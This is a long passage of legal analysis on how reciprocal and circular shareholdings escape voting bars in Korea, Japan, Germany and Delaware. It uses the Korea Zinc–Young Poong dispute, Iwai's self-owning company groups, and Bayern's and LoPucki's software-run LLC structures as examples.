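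Both were injunction cases, in which a court decides on limited evidence whether to grant temporary relief. According to Young Poong, the High Court had acknowledged that the main lawsuit would allow more time to examine the evidence. The April decision was final only on the request for an injunction, although Korea Zinc's release called it a "final judgment". It left open whether the March resolutions were valid and whether a court would find abuse after a full hearing.

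### Two judgments on the merits

On 10 July 2026, the Seoul Central District Court ordered Korea Zinc's chief executive, Park Ki-deok, to pay Young Poong 100 million won in damages over the January meeting. Park had chaired that meeting and was also a director of SMC. As 양길모 reports, the judges found that Park took a direct part in creating the reciprocal holding and had said that the purpose of the bar was to defend control. Young Poong had asked for a postponement so that lawyers could examine the issue, but Park went ahead. The judges held this was an intentional wrong. They also thought shareholders would probably have rejected the cap and management's outside directors if Young Poong had voted.

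Personal liability could deter executives from trying this again, but 100 million won is a small sum compared with control of Korea Zinc.

Management suffered its larger defeat on 12 November 2026, when another division of the same court annulled the March 2025 resolutions on the cap and on the election of directors and audit committee members. According to 전준강's *영풍 의결권 막은 고려아연 주총 결의 취소* (2026), the judges rejected Young Poong's arguments about the conditions for a reciprocal holding, but held that a company cannot use the rule to take away an existing shareholder's vote to defend control. They did not give detailed reasons in court.

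This decision is hard to reconcile with the injunction case about the same meeting, in which three levels of court had found no abuse. Korea Zinc has appealed. It argues that courts should apply the rule objectively and consistently, whatever the motive for creating the holding (이, 2026, *법원 제동에 고려아연 즉각 항소···영풍 의결권 공방 2라운드*).

The outcome of the appeal could determine who controls the board. Management's side held 12 of the 19 seats after a meeting in September 2026 (Park, 2026, *Korea Zinc chairman's camp strengthens board control after winning audit committee seat*). Nine directors' terms end at the next annual meeting, and the alliance has since asked a court to suspend six directors (이, 2026, *최윤범 경영권 방어 '중대 기로'*). If all six come from management's side, suspending them would leave management with six of the 13 active directors.

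### The Fair Trade Commission's review

Korea's competition regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, is considering whether the loop itself was lawful. Korean competition law bans reciprocal holdings and new ownership loops between affiliated companies, but the ban applies only to domestic affiliates, as 전소연 (2026) explains in *호주 계열사 거쳐 영풍 의결권 봉쇄…공정위 판단 주목*. Korea Zinc's loop ran through an Australian affiliate, so the commission has to decide whether the company used its foreign affiliates to evade the ban.

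The commission's staff sent Korea Zinc a report in April 2026 setting out the suspected violation and their view on sanctions. The full commission had not ruled by 6 December 2026. The courts in the case about the March meeting found it difficult to see a breach of competition law, but they were deciding whether to grant an injunction over votes, whereas the commission is examining evasion directly.

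For now, Korean law treats foreign subsidiaries inconsistently. An Australian subsidiary can count under the voting limit, and so block a Korean shareholder's votes, but it does not count under the ban on creating the shareholding loop that triggers the limit. A finding of evasion would partly close this gap.

### The same rule at JB Financial

At JB Financial Group, the activist fund Align Partners Capital Management used Article 369(3) against a shareholder friendly to management. According to Kim and colleagues, the fund argued that JB Financial had formed a reciprocal holding through an investment partnership, and it obtained an injunction that stopped the shareholder from voting.

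Companies have used reciprocal holdings to secure friendly votes, and an outside shareholder used Article 369(3) to remove some of them. That is much closer to the rule's purpose than what happened at Korea Zinc, where management created the reciprocal holding and used the rule to remove hostile votes. The rule covers both cases because it depends on the size of the stake, not on how the shareholder intends to vote.

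### Should the motive matter?

There is a reasonable case for Korea Zinc's position. The person chairing a meeting has to decide within hours who may vote, and can check a share register much more easily than a motive. Motives are often mixed, since a company might buy a stake for business reasons and also welcome its effect on a hostile shareholder. Courts may also take a long time to examine motives. The November judgment came more than 19 months after the meeting, and by then the board had been running the company under the disputed cap.

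The case against barring Young Poong from voting is that it did not serve the purpose of the voting limit, because SMH's one-tenth stake in Young Poong gave Korea Zinc's board no influence over how Young Poong voted. Young Poong was trying to replace the board both before and after the purchase. The bar also stopped the shareholder most likely to hold the directors to account from voting, and the purchase that led to it used company money, in which the alliance had an economic interest of about 41 per cent.

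The second argument seems stronger, and it does not require courts to determine directors' motives. The law could stop a company from relying on a stake that it or its subsidiaries acquired after the record date, but let other shareholders rely on that stake against a friendly holder. Both of Korea Zinc's bars would then have failed, and a fund in Align's position could still have challenged a late exchange of shares between allies. Management could still buy its stake before the record date, but if the purchase became public in time, the opponent could move its shares to an entity outside the rule, as Young Poong tried to do too late.

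Kim and colleagues expect companies to use the limit as a defence more often as Korea tightens its regulation of companies' own shares. Outsiders also try to block votes. Before the September 2026 meeting, the alliance asked a court to bar shareholders on Choi's side from voting, arguing that they had misreported who lent the money for a purchase of Korea Zinc shares. The court refused, as 홍 (2026) reports in *법원, MBK·영풍 고려아연 의결권 금지 가처분 전부 기각*.

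### What it would cost in Japan or Delaware

Korea Zinc's defence was cheap, because SMC spent 57.5 billion won to stop Young Poong from voting shares worth more than 2 trillion won at the alliance's own valuation. About 8.1 million shares, or 71.11 per cent of those present, supported the cap in March 2025, so about 11.4 million shares were present without Young Poong's. Those made up at most 74.6 per cent of the company, so Young Poong's 25.4 per cent was at least 3.8 million shares. The alliance put the fair value of a share at about 560,000 won in a separate lawsuit over a buyback. *Young Poong, MBK vow appeal after W837b lawsuit defeat* (Im, 2026) reports that the alliance lost that lawsuit in October 2026.

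The table shows what the stakes required under other rules would cost at the price SMC paid. The estimates assume that each Young Poong share has one vote. They also assume that buying more shares would not raise the price, so the larger figures are probably too low.

| Rule | Stake needed in Young Poong | Approximate cost | Amount needed beyond the 10.33% SMC bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | More than 10% | 56 billion won | None |
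| Japan | 25% | 139 billion won | 14.67% |
| Delaware | More than 50% | 278 billion won | More than 39.67% |

Management could use Japan's rule in the same way, and one condition would be easier to meet, because SMC would probably have counted as a subsidiary whatever its legal form. The main obstacle is the size of the stake required. Choi's side had a tenth of Young Poong ready to sell, but SMC would have had to buy nearly another 15 per cent from other shareholders, which is difficult to do overnight.

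Delaware's rule makes it hard for a board to disable an opponent's votes this way. Korea Zinc would have needed a majority of the votes in Young Poong, and with that majority it could have replaced Young Poong's board and ended the challenge without barring Young Poong from voting its shares. If the holders of half the votes refused to sell, Korea Zinc could not have bought a majority at any price. Its directors would also have had to justify the purchase under their duty of loyalty, as in *Speiser v. Baker*. The majority threshold that makes this tactic difficult also lets two friendly companies vote 45 per cent stakes in each other.

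Management can use any of these rules only against an opponent whose own shares are for sale. Young Poong was vulnerable because it is a listed company with a large shareholder on Choi's side. MBK held its stake through a company it had set up for the purpose, so Korea Zinc had no obvious way to buy a tenth of that company, and MBK kept its votes.

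## How several small stakes can add up to a closed loop

Korea's one-tenth rule helped Korea Zinc's managers because a subsidiary had crossed the limit. Companies that want to use their votes to support each other have to stay under it. They can do this by spreading their stakes across more companies, because the voting bars in Delaware, Japan, Korea and Germany apply to each pair of companies separately. These laws count a subsidiary's stake as its parent's, but they ordinarily don't combine the stakes of allied companies.

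### Iwai's twelve companies

Iwai made this argument about limits on share ownership in 1999. French law already restricted reciprocal holdings above 10 per cent. Japanese law prohibited a bank from owning more than 5 per cent of a domestic company, and American law allowed a bank holding company to own up to 5 per cent of another company's voting shares.

Suppose twelve companies, one of which may be a bank holding company, each own 5 per cent of each of the others. Each company's eleven fellow members then together own 55 per cent of it. No member has exceeded any of the limits, but the outside shareholders cannot outvote the group. With 52 companies, stakes of 1 per cent are enough, because the other 51 members together own 51 per cent of each company. Iwai concluded that it is "practically impossible to prevent" companies from becoming their own owners if they want to.

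In 1938, Martin Wolff compared a company that owns itself to a foundation. Alfred Conard called such a company "holderless" in 1976, and Meir Dan-Cohen called it "ownerless" in 1986. Dan-Cohen also pictured the corporation as a machine with artificial intelligence. Iwai replied that a self-owning company does have an owner, itself, and is therefore the most complete person that company law can produce. The disagreement makes little difference to voting law, since all four accepted that no human shareholder controls such a company.

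Iwai wanted to explain how one body of company law can support both shareholder-run companies and largely autonomous ones, and returns to this theme in *What is a Business Corporation?* (2025). The claim that nobody can prevent self-ownership is stronger than the example supports, because the arrangement gets around rules that apply to each stake separately but would be caught by a rule that added the stakes together.

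### The smallest group that escapes each rule

Suppose *n* companies each own a fraction *s* of each of the others. The group then owns (*n* − 1)*s* of each company. It holds a majority once this fraction exceeds one half, and no outside shareholders remain once it reaches one.

A rule that compares companies in pairs limits only the size of each stake. If it allows stakes up to and including *s*, the smallest group that can own more than half of every member has 2 plus the whole-number part of 1/(2*s*) members. For *s* = 5 per cent, that is 2 + 10 = 12, which is Iwai's figure. The smallest group that can own all of every member has 1 plus 1/*s* members, with 1/*s* rounded up to a whole number.

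| Rule | Largest equal stake that escapes it | Members needed to own more than half | Members needed to own everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| California | 25% | 4 | 5 |
| Germany | 25% | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | Just under 25% | 4 | 6 |
| Korea | 10% | 7 | 11 |
| France | 10% | 7 | 11 |
| Italy, most listed companies | 3% | 18 | 35 |

Germany and Japan differ in the last column because the German limit applies only to stakes of *more than* a quarter. Five German companies can therefore hold all of one another's shares, with each owning exactly a quarter of each of the others. Japan's limit applies at a quarter *or more*, so the loop needs a sixth company.

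The German limit is less strict than it looks, because a company above it can still vote a quarter of the shares. Suppose three unlisted companies each own 26 per cent of each of the others. At each company's shareholder meeting, the other two can together vote 50 per cent of the shares and outsiders can vote 48 per cent, so three companies are enough to keep control. In listed companies, the separate ban on voting in supervisory board elections prevents this once the companies know of the reciprocal holdings.

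According to Fest's *Konzerneingangskontrolle* (2026), five unlisted companies that each own exactly a quarter of each of the others also escape the German duty to give notice of a large stake, because that duty has the same threshold.

### Five companies under different rules

Suppose five companies have 100 shares each, and each company owns 20 shares in each of the other four. The public owns the remaining 20 shares in each company.

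Delaware's rule lets the group cast all its votes, because 20 per cent is not a majority. The rules of California, Germany and Japan do the same, because 20 per cent is below a quarter. Each board can count on 80 votes from its four allies, so the public's 20 votes cannot change the outcome.

Under Korea's rule, all 80 of the group's votes disappear because every company owns more than a tenth of each of its shareholders in the group. Only the public's 20 shares can then elect the board. This restores outside control, but it also makes control cheap to buy. Someone who owns 11 per cent of the company's shares has a majority of the remaining votes and can choose the directors, and the rule doesn't stop that buyer from being a friend of the existing board.

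French law would require each company to reduce its stakes to 10 per cent unless the companies agreed on another way to comply. Until the sales, the four allies could still vote 10 shares each, giving them 40 votes to the public's 20. If outsiders then bought the surplus shares, the public would have 60 votes to the allies' 40.

The outcome in Korea and France depends on how the companies arrange their holdings. Suppose the same five companies form a circle, and each owns 40 shares in each of the next two.

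| Company | Owns 40 shares in each of | Shareholders inside the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 5 and 1 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 5 and 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |

The group still owns 80 per cent of every company, and each company owns as many shares as before, but no two companies own shares in each other. Korea's rule bars company 4 from voting in company 1 only if company 1 or its subsidiaries own more than a tenth of company 4. Company 1 owns no shares in company 4. It also has no subsidiaries, because it owns less than half of companies 2 and 3. All 80 votes therefore count. The French and Italian limits on reciprocal holdings do not apply either, because they too cover only companies that own shares in each other.

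If the companies raise each stake from 40 to 50 shares, the group owns all the companies' shares, but no company holds a majority of another. This requires at least five companies. If no company holds a majority of another, each needs at least two shareholders inside the group, so *n* companies need at least 2*n* holdings. If no holdings are reciprocal, each pair of companies can have only one holding between them. That allows at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 holdings, which reaches 2*n* only when *n* is at least five.

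The Korean figures of 7 and 11 therefore describe only groups with equal stakes in every direction. A group that plans its holdings can manage with five, which suggests that lowering the threshold would do little to stop such a group. Korea's separate competition-law ban on new ownership loops could still apply, but only if the companies are domestic affiliates of one another.

### What "indirectly" adds

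Pairwise rules do better against a simple ring of majority stakes, in which A owns 60 per cent of B, B owns 60 per cent of C, and C owns 60 per cent of A. The Delaware Code also counts a majority held "indirectly", so C may not vote its shares in A, B may not vote its shares in C, and A may not vote its shares in B, if a court avoids the circularity in the statute's wording. The outside shareholders, who hold the other 40 per cent of each company, then elect all three boards. The result is the same in Japan, Korea and Germany, where B's stake in C counts as A's because B is A's subsidiary.

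The result changes if every stake in the ring is 45 per cent. No company then owns a majority of another, and no two companies own shares in each other, so neither Delaware's rule nor Korea's applies, even though opponents of any board need 51 of the 55 outside shares. The Japanese and German rules apply only if there is enough other evidence that one company controls the next.

The word "indirectly" could also cover the group of five if a court multiplied stakes along each chain. Let *x* be the fraction of company B that A owns, both directly and through the chains. A owns 20 per cent directly. B's three other shareholders in the group also own 20 per cent each, and A owns *x* of each of them. So *x* = 0.2 + 0.6*x*, which gives one half. That is just short of a majority, but stakes of 21 per cent would give about 57 per cent. In a group of this kind that owns all its own shares, *x* is always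 100 per cent, because no outsider has a share of the profits.

Multiplication would therefore catch every fully closed group with equal stakes, including the group of three in the table. But it would miss the ring of 60 per cent stakes, where A's interest in C is only 36 per cent. Following control from company to company is the better method for a rule about votes, and it would catch the ring but miss the group of three.

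### Could a court treat the group as one holder?

A Delaware judge who found the majority test too narrow could rely on *Speiser v. Baker*, where the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that a company's shares may "belong to" it even when it lacks a majority of the votes in the holder. Health-Chem, the company in that case, had an indirect interest of about 39.9 per cent in itself. Each company in the group of five is similar in this important respect, with an indirect interest of 40 per cent in itself. Its four allies together own 80 per cent of it, and it owns half of each ally, counting both direct and indirect holdings.

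The arrangement resembles *Speiser* less when each shareholder is considered separately. Health-Chem owned 95 per cent of the equity in Health Med, a shell with no other substantial asset. Each of the five companies directly owns only a fifth of each ally, and the allies may have real businesses. A court would have to treat the shares of four separate companies as belonging to the issuer because the four act together, which goes considerably further than *Speiser*.

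The duty of loyalty looks more promising. If directors spend company money on a network of stakes whose only function is to keep them in office, a court can intervene without deciding who owns the shares. But the court would need evidence of that purpose, and companies can usually offer some business reason for a 20 per cent investment. Evidence would be harder to find if an AI system in each firm had chosen the investments separately.

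German law offers another possible way to bar these votes. *Grundbegriffe des Konzernrechts (Teil 2/2)* (Fest, 2026) notes that a joint venture can depend on two or more enterprises at once. If four of the five companies had a firm arrangement to run the fifth together, the fifth could count as controlled by each of them and would then lose its votes in all four. If the same were true of every company, all 80 votes would be barred, even though no stake exceeds a quarter.

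Japan's definition of a subsidiary might have a similar effect, because it can take account of close allies' votes. If B became A's subsidiary in this way, their combined 40 per cent of C would stop C from voting in A. But in both countries, the argument depends on evidence of control or coordination, which the simple thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Money, disclosure and loyalty

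Building such a group can be very expensive. Suppose each of the five companies starts with assets of 100, no debts and 100 shares in public hands. To buy 20 shares in each of the other four at a price of 1, each company has to spend 80. That money goes to the selling shareholders and leaves the company with only 20 of its original assets, so the group has in effect returned four fifths of its assets to the public. Established companies with factories and staff could seldom do that.

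The companies can avoid most of this cost by issuing new shares. Suppose each company sells 100 new shares to each of the other four, charging each buyer 100. Each company then pays 400 and receives 400. It needs only the 100 in cash it already has, because the companies can trade in four rounds and reuse the same cash each time. Afterwards each company has 500 shares outstanding, of which the other four own 400, and still has its 100 in cash.

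Companies have used this method in practice. According to Weinstein, an economist at Harvard, the usual account is that Japanese firms protected themselves from foreign takeovers through private sales of shares between companies.

Existing shareholders can resist dilution if they have a right to buy new shares in proportion to their holdings. Fest also warns that under German law a payment for new shares may sometimes be an unlawful return of capital when the company receiving the payment owns shares in the company making it. Neither obstacle would do much to stop a founder who sets up all the companies at once and arranges their holdings in a one-way circle. The founder would be the only shareholder who could object, and no company would be paying one of its own shareholders. The cost objection is therefore weak for companies created for this purpose. AI systems would weaken it further by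 making many small companies cheaper to run.

Takeover and disclosure rules can also make a closed loop harder to build, mostly for listed companies. American and Japanese law ordinarily require investors to report stakes above 5 per cent, so the stakes held by Iwai's twelve companies would be exactly at the limit and those held by the 52 far below it. Many European countries require anyone who gains control of a listed company, often defined as 30 per cent of the votes, to offer to buy the remaining shares.

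These rules can count cooperating investors' stakes together. In Japan, an agreement to vote together can make investors "joint holders", although the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune describes a recent exception for agreements that meet certain criteria. Disclosure warns outside shareholders but does not by itself restore their control. A compulsory offer lets them sell, but if they all accept, the loop closes completely. Using AI does not remove either duty, but it would make both easier to avoid if it let firms vote alike without an agreement.

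Keeping the members loyal is the hardest part for companies run by people. Iwai's twelve companies need 132 separate holdings, and the 52 need 2,652. The smallest groups also have almost no margin. If one of a company's eleven allies changes sides, the company's board and its opponents each have 50 per cent of the votes. Any member could sell its stake to a bidder at a good price, or use it to get favours from the rest.

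Japan's experience suggests that such arrangements can last a long time. In a survey that Iwai cites, 84 per cent of the listed companies believed that friendly, stable shareholders held more than half of their shares. The arrangements broke up when members needed money. 宮島, in *日本企業の株式所有構造の進化*, finds that sales by banks in the early 2000s helped raise the share of outsiders, such as institutional investors, to about 60 per cent. 宮島 and 新田 (2011), in *株式所有構造の多様化とその帰結*, date the wider shift from the banking crisis of 1997. They also find a small, partial revival of reciprocal holdings in the late 2000s, mainly for entrenchment.

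Of these obstacles, AI would probably reduce disagreement between members the most. Software can track thousands of holdings, and copies of one system with similar instructions may vote the same way without meeting or exchanging promises. AI-run firms with different owners or instructions could still disagree. Cash shortages would also remain a problem, since an AI-run firm facing insolvency has as much reason to sell its stakes as a Japanese bank did.

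### A rule that adds up the group's holdings

American law has a rule for groups, but it covers only registered investment companies, such as mutual funds. The U.S. Code's *Proxies; voting trusts; circular ownership* bars such a company from buying another's voting securities if it knows that "circular ownership" exists between them or will result. Circular ownership requires a group of at least three companies, in which each owns more than 3 per cent of the votes in at least one other member and another member owns more than 3 per cent of the votes in it. If the investment company learns only after a purchase that it has created such a group, it has a year to undo it.

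The definition covers the five companies in either arrangement, Iwai's twelve, and the rings of 60 and 45 per cent stakes. It does not cover the 52 companies with 1 per cent stakes. It requires proof only of the pattern of ownership, not of an agreement. But the definition is also too broad. Suppose A and B own 4 per cent of each other, and so do C and D, with no link between the two pairs. Read literally, the definition treats all four companies as a group, so circular ownership exists between A and C.

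A voting bar could instead apply whenever the members of a group together own more than half of the votes in every member, however small each stake is. The members could then not vote their shares in one another, so the outside shareholders would elect the boards. In the group of five, this would give them control in every arrangement, including the one-way circle. It would not help in a fully closed loop, which has no outside shareholders.

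Deciding which companies belong to the group is difficult. German law defines a group of equals, in which companies have unified management but none controls another. According to Fest, the prevailing view is that they must pool their cash under central financial management, and that shared managers and joint meetings are only supporting evidence. This definition is too narrow for identifying closed loops, because five companies can re-elect each other's boards for decades without a common treasury.

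Shareholders can also adopt their own limit. Under Germany's *§ 134 AktG*, the articles of an unlisted company may cap any one shareholder's votes and count shares owned by other companies in the same corporate group toward that cap. But the cap relies on the same definition of a group, and shareholders have to adopt it before the group is large enough to block it.

The law could instead identify the group from shareholdings alone. An official would start with all companies, strike out each one in which the remaining companies together own half of the votes or less, and repeat this until no more dropped out. A parent whose shares mostly belong to individuals drops out in the first round, and its subsidiaries drop out in the next because their parent no longer counts. The group of five and Iwai's twelve remain. The subsidiaries of any remaining company also remain, so the law would have to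 let a parent vote in a subsidiary that owns no shares in the parent, directly or through other companies, because otherwise nobody could elect the subsidiary's board.

A majority test is objective, but it could miss a group held together by many small stakes. In 1993, by Iwai's figures, the Sumitomo group's twenty core companies owned stakes in nearly all of each other, mostly of a few per cent. Sumitomo Life, a mutual insurer, issued no shares, but together the companies owned between 17.2 and 48.2 per cent of every other member, so the test would have caught none of them.

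Even if the test were lowered to a fifth, no company would remain after three rounds. Sumitomo Life and three companies just below a fifth would drop out in the first round, twelve more would follow once the stakes held by those four no longer counted, and the last four would drop out in the third. Much of the group's strength came from Sumitomo Life, which owned up to 8.9 per cent of each of the other members but counts as an outsider because no company could own shares in it.

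The pairwise rules would have done little better. No stake in the figures reached Japan's 25 per cent threshold. Only two were clearly above Korea's 10 per cent, and in one of those cases the company whose shares were held owned none in its shareholder. Korea's rule would have removed Sumitomo Bakelite's 0.1 per cent of the votes in Sumitomo Chemical. It might also have removed Sumitomo Metal Mining's 1.2 per cent of the votes in the group's trust bank, because the bank's stake in Sumitomo Metal Mining is given as 10.0 per cent and may be just over the threshold.

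A legislature could lower the group threshold further, but that would restrict many ordinary alliances. A majority test seems the better starting point because companies are unlikely to own most of each other by accident. It would stop the groups in Iwai's argument, but not looser groups that depend on low attendance at meetings or on friendly shareholders outside the loop.

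## LLCs, trusts and other holders the rules may not reach

The loops described so far consist of companies with shares. A founder can also build a loop out of LLCs, whose members can settle almost everything by contract, or put an LLC or a trust between a corporation and its own shares. Legislators wrote most voting bars with corporations in mind, so some of these arrangements fall outside them.

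### Two LLCs that own each other

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Shawn Bayern argues that American law already lets software run a legal entity with no human owner. Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, first proposed the *zero-member LLC* in 2014. A founder creates an LLC with himself or herself as the only member and gives it an operating agreement under which it does whatever a software system decides. The founder then transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the LLC and leaves. The LLC now has no members, but it can still own property, make contracts and sue.

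A court might hold that an LLC cannot carry on without a member. Bayern's other technique avoids that problem by using two LLCs, here called X and Y:

1. The founder creates X and Y and is the only member of each.
2. The founder gives each an operating agreement that defers to software.
3. The founder has X admit Y as a member, and Y admit X.
4. The founder leaves both.

Each LLC now has exactly one member, the other LLC. X and Y are the LLC equivalent of a fully closed loop.

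If LLCs X and Y were corporations, a statute like Delaware's would restrict their votes in each other. Bayern points out that a typical LLC statute has no such restriction, because its drafters were not concerned with takeovers of public companies. Bayern adds that neither LLC needs to vote, since each operating agreement determines what its LLC does. Votes would matter only if a member wanted to change the agreement, admit another member or close the business.

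Extending Delaware's rule to LLC memberships would do nothing about X and Y, because they have no outside owners. It would help outside investors if X and Y each held 60 per cent of the votes in the other and human investors held the rest. Under a typical LLC statute, X and Y could outvote those investors indefinitely. The investors would have to rely on the operating agreements they accepted or ask a court to dissolve the LLCs, which Bayern says courts very rarely do.

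Bayern also describes a way to get nearly the same result without a loop. An LLC could have 1,000 members who do not know one another, with an operating agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any new decision. The founder could pay 20 of them to vote against everything, although 11 would be enough. None of the LLC's many outside members could then change what the software does. A law requiring every LLC to have human members would achieve little unless it also gave those members some power.

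### Would a court allow it?

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer argues that courts would not accept an LLC with no members. According to Bayern, Scherer relies heavily on statutory definitions. New York, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that an organisation stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Scherer also thinks that judges would reject a memberless LLC as absurd, because legislators never meant to let software run a business by itself.

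Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets an LLC exist temporarily without members. The statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Nevada's statute has similar wording in the version FindLaw lists as current in January 2025. A uniform act dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Bayern writes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that more than twenty states base their LLC laws on that act.

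The definitions seem a weak ground for Scherer's conclusion about the zero-member LLC, but the conclusion is plausible. Legislators probably allowed a gap without members so that, for example, an heir could replace a member who had died. A judge could reasonably hold that "such other period" must end. Bayern's best answer is that even a dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years.

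Bayern also argues that courts would find it hard to act. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It is not clear who was wronged or why the seller should get the house back. This is a good reason not to undo the sale but a weaker reason to let the LLC carry on, since a court could leave past transactions alone and still order the LLC to close. Bayern accepts that the state could bring proceedings to dissolve such an LLC, as it could with any other.

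These objections have little force against X and Y, because each has a member. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), finds Bayern's reading of the memberless LLC "questionable" but accepts that the two-LLC technique works. LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, regards such entities as a serious danger, so he has no reason to exaggerate how easy they are to create. Bayern also reads Scherer as conceding that founders could get the same result in practice by other means. A judge could still find a cross-owned pair absurd, but would have to explain why one LLC may not be the only member of another, which is a common arrangement.

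No court appears to have ruled on either technique. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) notes that several states have changed their laws to accommodate businesses run entirely by computer code, but Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI, as *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses. Such laws do not obviously affect Bayern's techniques, because the legal person is the LLC, not the software.

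### A corporation whose LLC owns its shares

Delaware's 2021 amendment matters more for loops that combine corporations and LLCs. Suppose a Delaware corporation, C, is the only member of an LLC that owns 60 of C's 100 shares, and the public owns the other 40.

Before the amendment, an LLC did not count as "another corporation" under section 160(c), so a challenger would have had to argue that the 60 shares belonged to C. *Italo* made that a strong argument, since C owns the whole LLC. The amended rule covers the LLC directly, because C has all of its voting power and controls it. The LLC therefore can't vote its 60 shares, and the public shareholders elect C's board.

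An operating agreement like those Bayern describes makes the case harder. Suppose software decides how the LLC votes, and nobody can change the agreement without the consent of an outsider who will never give it. The uniform act allows an agreement to require an outsider's approval for changes. C is still the only member, but it arguably has no voting power in the LLC and does not control it.

The shares could still "belong to" C as Chancellor Allen read that phrase in *Speiser v. Baker*. C has all of the LLC's equity and, on this view, none of its votes, an even wider gap between equity and votes than Health-Chem had in that case. But Health-Chem could have converted its stock and taken control at any time, and C has no such right, which helps the defence. C's managers could also say that they do not choose how the LLC votes.

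A court should probably bar the votes anyway. C's managers spent C's money on the shares and agreed to the terms on which the software votes them. If those terms favour the sitting board, the managers have fixed the outcome of future elections, which harms the public at least as much as if the managers voted the shares each year. The case for a bar would be weaker if the LLC had its own business and other people were entitled to most of its profits.

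Statutes that still refer only to corporations are more open to dispute. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) quotes the Model Business Corporation Act's rule, which applied to shares owned by "a second corporation". Where a state keeps that wording, C could put its shares in an LLC, and the public would have to persuade a judge that the shares really belonged to C.

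### Two corporations and no shareholders

LoPucki shows how a founder might use corporations without needing votes. Suppose P owns all the shares of S and has never issued any shares of its own. Each company's certificate of incorporation provides that it has no board and that the other company manages it. One software system directs both companies.

The design depends on a clause in Delaware's corporation law under which a board manages the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the law or the certificate. To test it, LoPucki formed a company called BA 230 Corporation, with a certificate that replaced its board with an LLC, and the state issued the charter. A state official's acceptance of the filing is some evidence that the design works, but much weaker evidence than a court judgment would be. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* takes the opposite view, that current law requires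 corporate managers to be natural persons.

If LoPucki is right, section 160(c) does not apply, because S owns no shares in P and manages it under P's certificate. Delaware courts also judge a step taken under one section of the corporation law by that section alone, even if another section would have prevented the same result. In *Speiser*, the duty of loyalty limited this kind of planning, but P has no shareholders who could claim a breach of that duty.

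Some courts have treated the people who set up a company as its owners even though it never issued shares, so the founder of P might later claim control. To prevent this, LoPucki proposes that another entity set up the two companies, give up any rights in them and then dissolve.

LoPucki also quotes the Delaware Court of Chancery's 2001 response to the Best Lock plaintiffs, who argued that section 160(c) removes the votes of every company in an ordinary loop of majority stakes. The court thought it would be "inequitable and anomalous" for a parent to lose both its own votes in its subsidiary and the subsidiary's votes in the parent. This counts against reading the section to bar both blocks when companies A and B each own 60 of the other's 100 shares. But the court's reasoning depends on one company being the parent, and a judge has no obvious way to choose between A and B, so barring both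 blocks is still defensible.

### A company as trustee of its own shares

In a trust, a trustee owns property but must use it for a beneficiary or a purpose. Suppose C is the trustee of a trust that holds 60 of C's own 100 shares. Whether C can vote those shares depends on whom the trust is for, because section 160(c) makes an exception for stock held in a fiduciary capacity.

C may vote the shares if it holds them in trust for a family with no other connection to it. If C is the beneficiary, the exception should not apply, because C owes no duty to anyone else. The shares then belong to C, much as the insurer's shares did in *Ex parte Holmes*.

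Suppose two allied companies, C and D, each have 100 shares, and each holds 60 of its own shares in trust for the other. Read literally, the exception for shares held as a fiduciary lets each board vote a majority of its own company's shares. This is worse for outside shareholders than an ordinary loop, because neither board needs its ally's cooperation at the meeting.

A court would have good reason to reject this, because the exception exists to protect people who depend on a trustee. D's board, which enforces the trust against C, wants C's board to stay in office. The European exception covers shares that a controlled company holds for someone else, but only if that person is an outsider. Delaware could usefully add the same condition.

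A trust with a purpose but no human beneficiary is more difficult. As Bayern (2016) notes, the law has long allowed trusts for the care of pets. If a founder can set up a trust to keep an online archive running and make C its trustee, C may be a fiduciary in the full sense, but there would be no beneficiary to complain if C's managers voted the shares to keep themselves in office. California's stricter rule for trustees works better here, because if neither the trust's creator nor a beneficiary can give instructions, only an independent co-trustee could vote the shares.

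### Loops that cross borders

Under the *internal affairs doctrine*, the law of the place where a company was formed governs relations among the company, its directors, officers and shareholders, including votes at the company's meetings. The doctrine does not cover matters such as contracts and accidents, which can arise for people as well as companies.

In *McDermott Inc. v. Lewis* (1987), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the internal affairs doctrine to a subsidiary that held its parent's shares. In a 1982 reorganisation, McDermott Incorporated, a Delaware company, became a 92 per cent subsidiary of McDermott International, a Panamanian company. The subsidiary kept about 10 per cent of the votes in its new parent, and the public held the rest. The stated aim was to save tax, but the prospectus disclosed that management could use the 10 per cent to oppose a takeover.

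Delaware's rule would have barred those votes if the parent had been a Delaware company. Panama had a similar rule, but it covered only companies that had registered with its securities commission or sold shares on the market in Panama, and the parent had done neither. Three experts on Panamanian law agreed that the subsidiary could vote, but the lower court applied the American ban anyway. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed because Panama's law governed the Panamanian parent's meetings. It added that applying section 160(c) to a foreign company with no connection to Delaware would be unconstitutional.

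By then the dispute no longer mattered to the parties. The parent had registered with the Panamanian commission after the oral argument, which brought it under Panama's own ban. The court decided the case anyway because of its importance to Delaware law.

A federal appeals court had reached the opposite result in *Norlin v. Rooney, Pace* in 1984. Norlin, another Panamanian company, faced a hostile bid and issued more than 800,000 voting shares to a subsidiary, as part of a plan to give friendly holders 49 per cent of the votes. The appeals court applied New York's ban because Norlin had its main office in New York. The Delaware judges declined to follow *Norlin*, and pointed out that the stake in *McDermott* was small and that nobody was threatening a bid. They said they could deal with entrenchment in a takeover if it arose.

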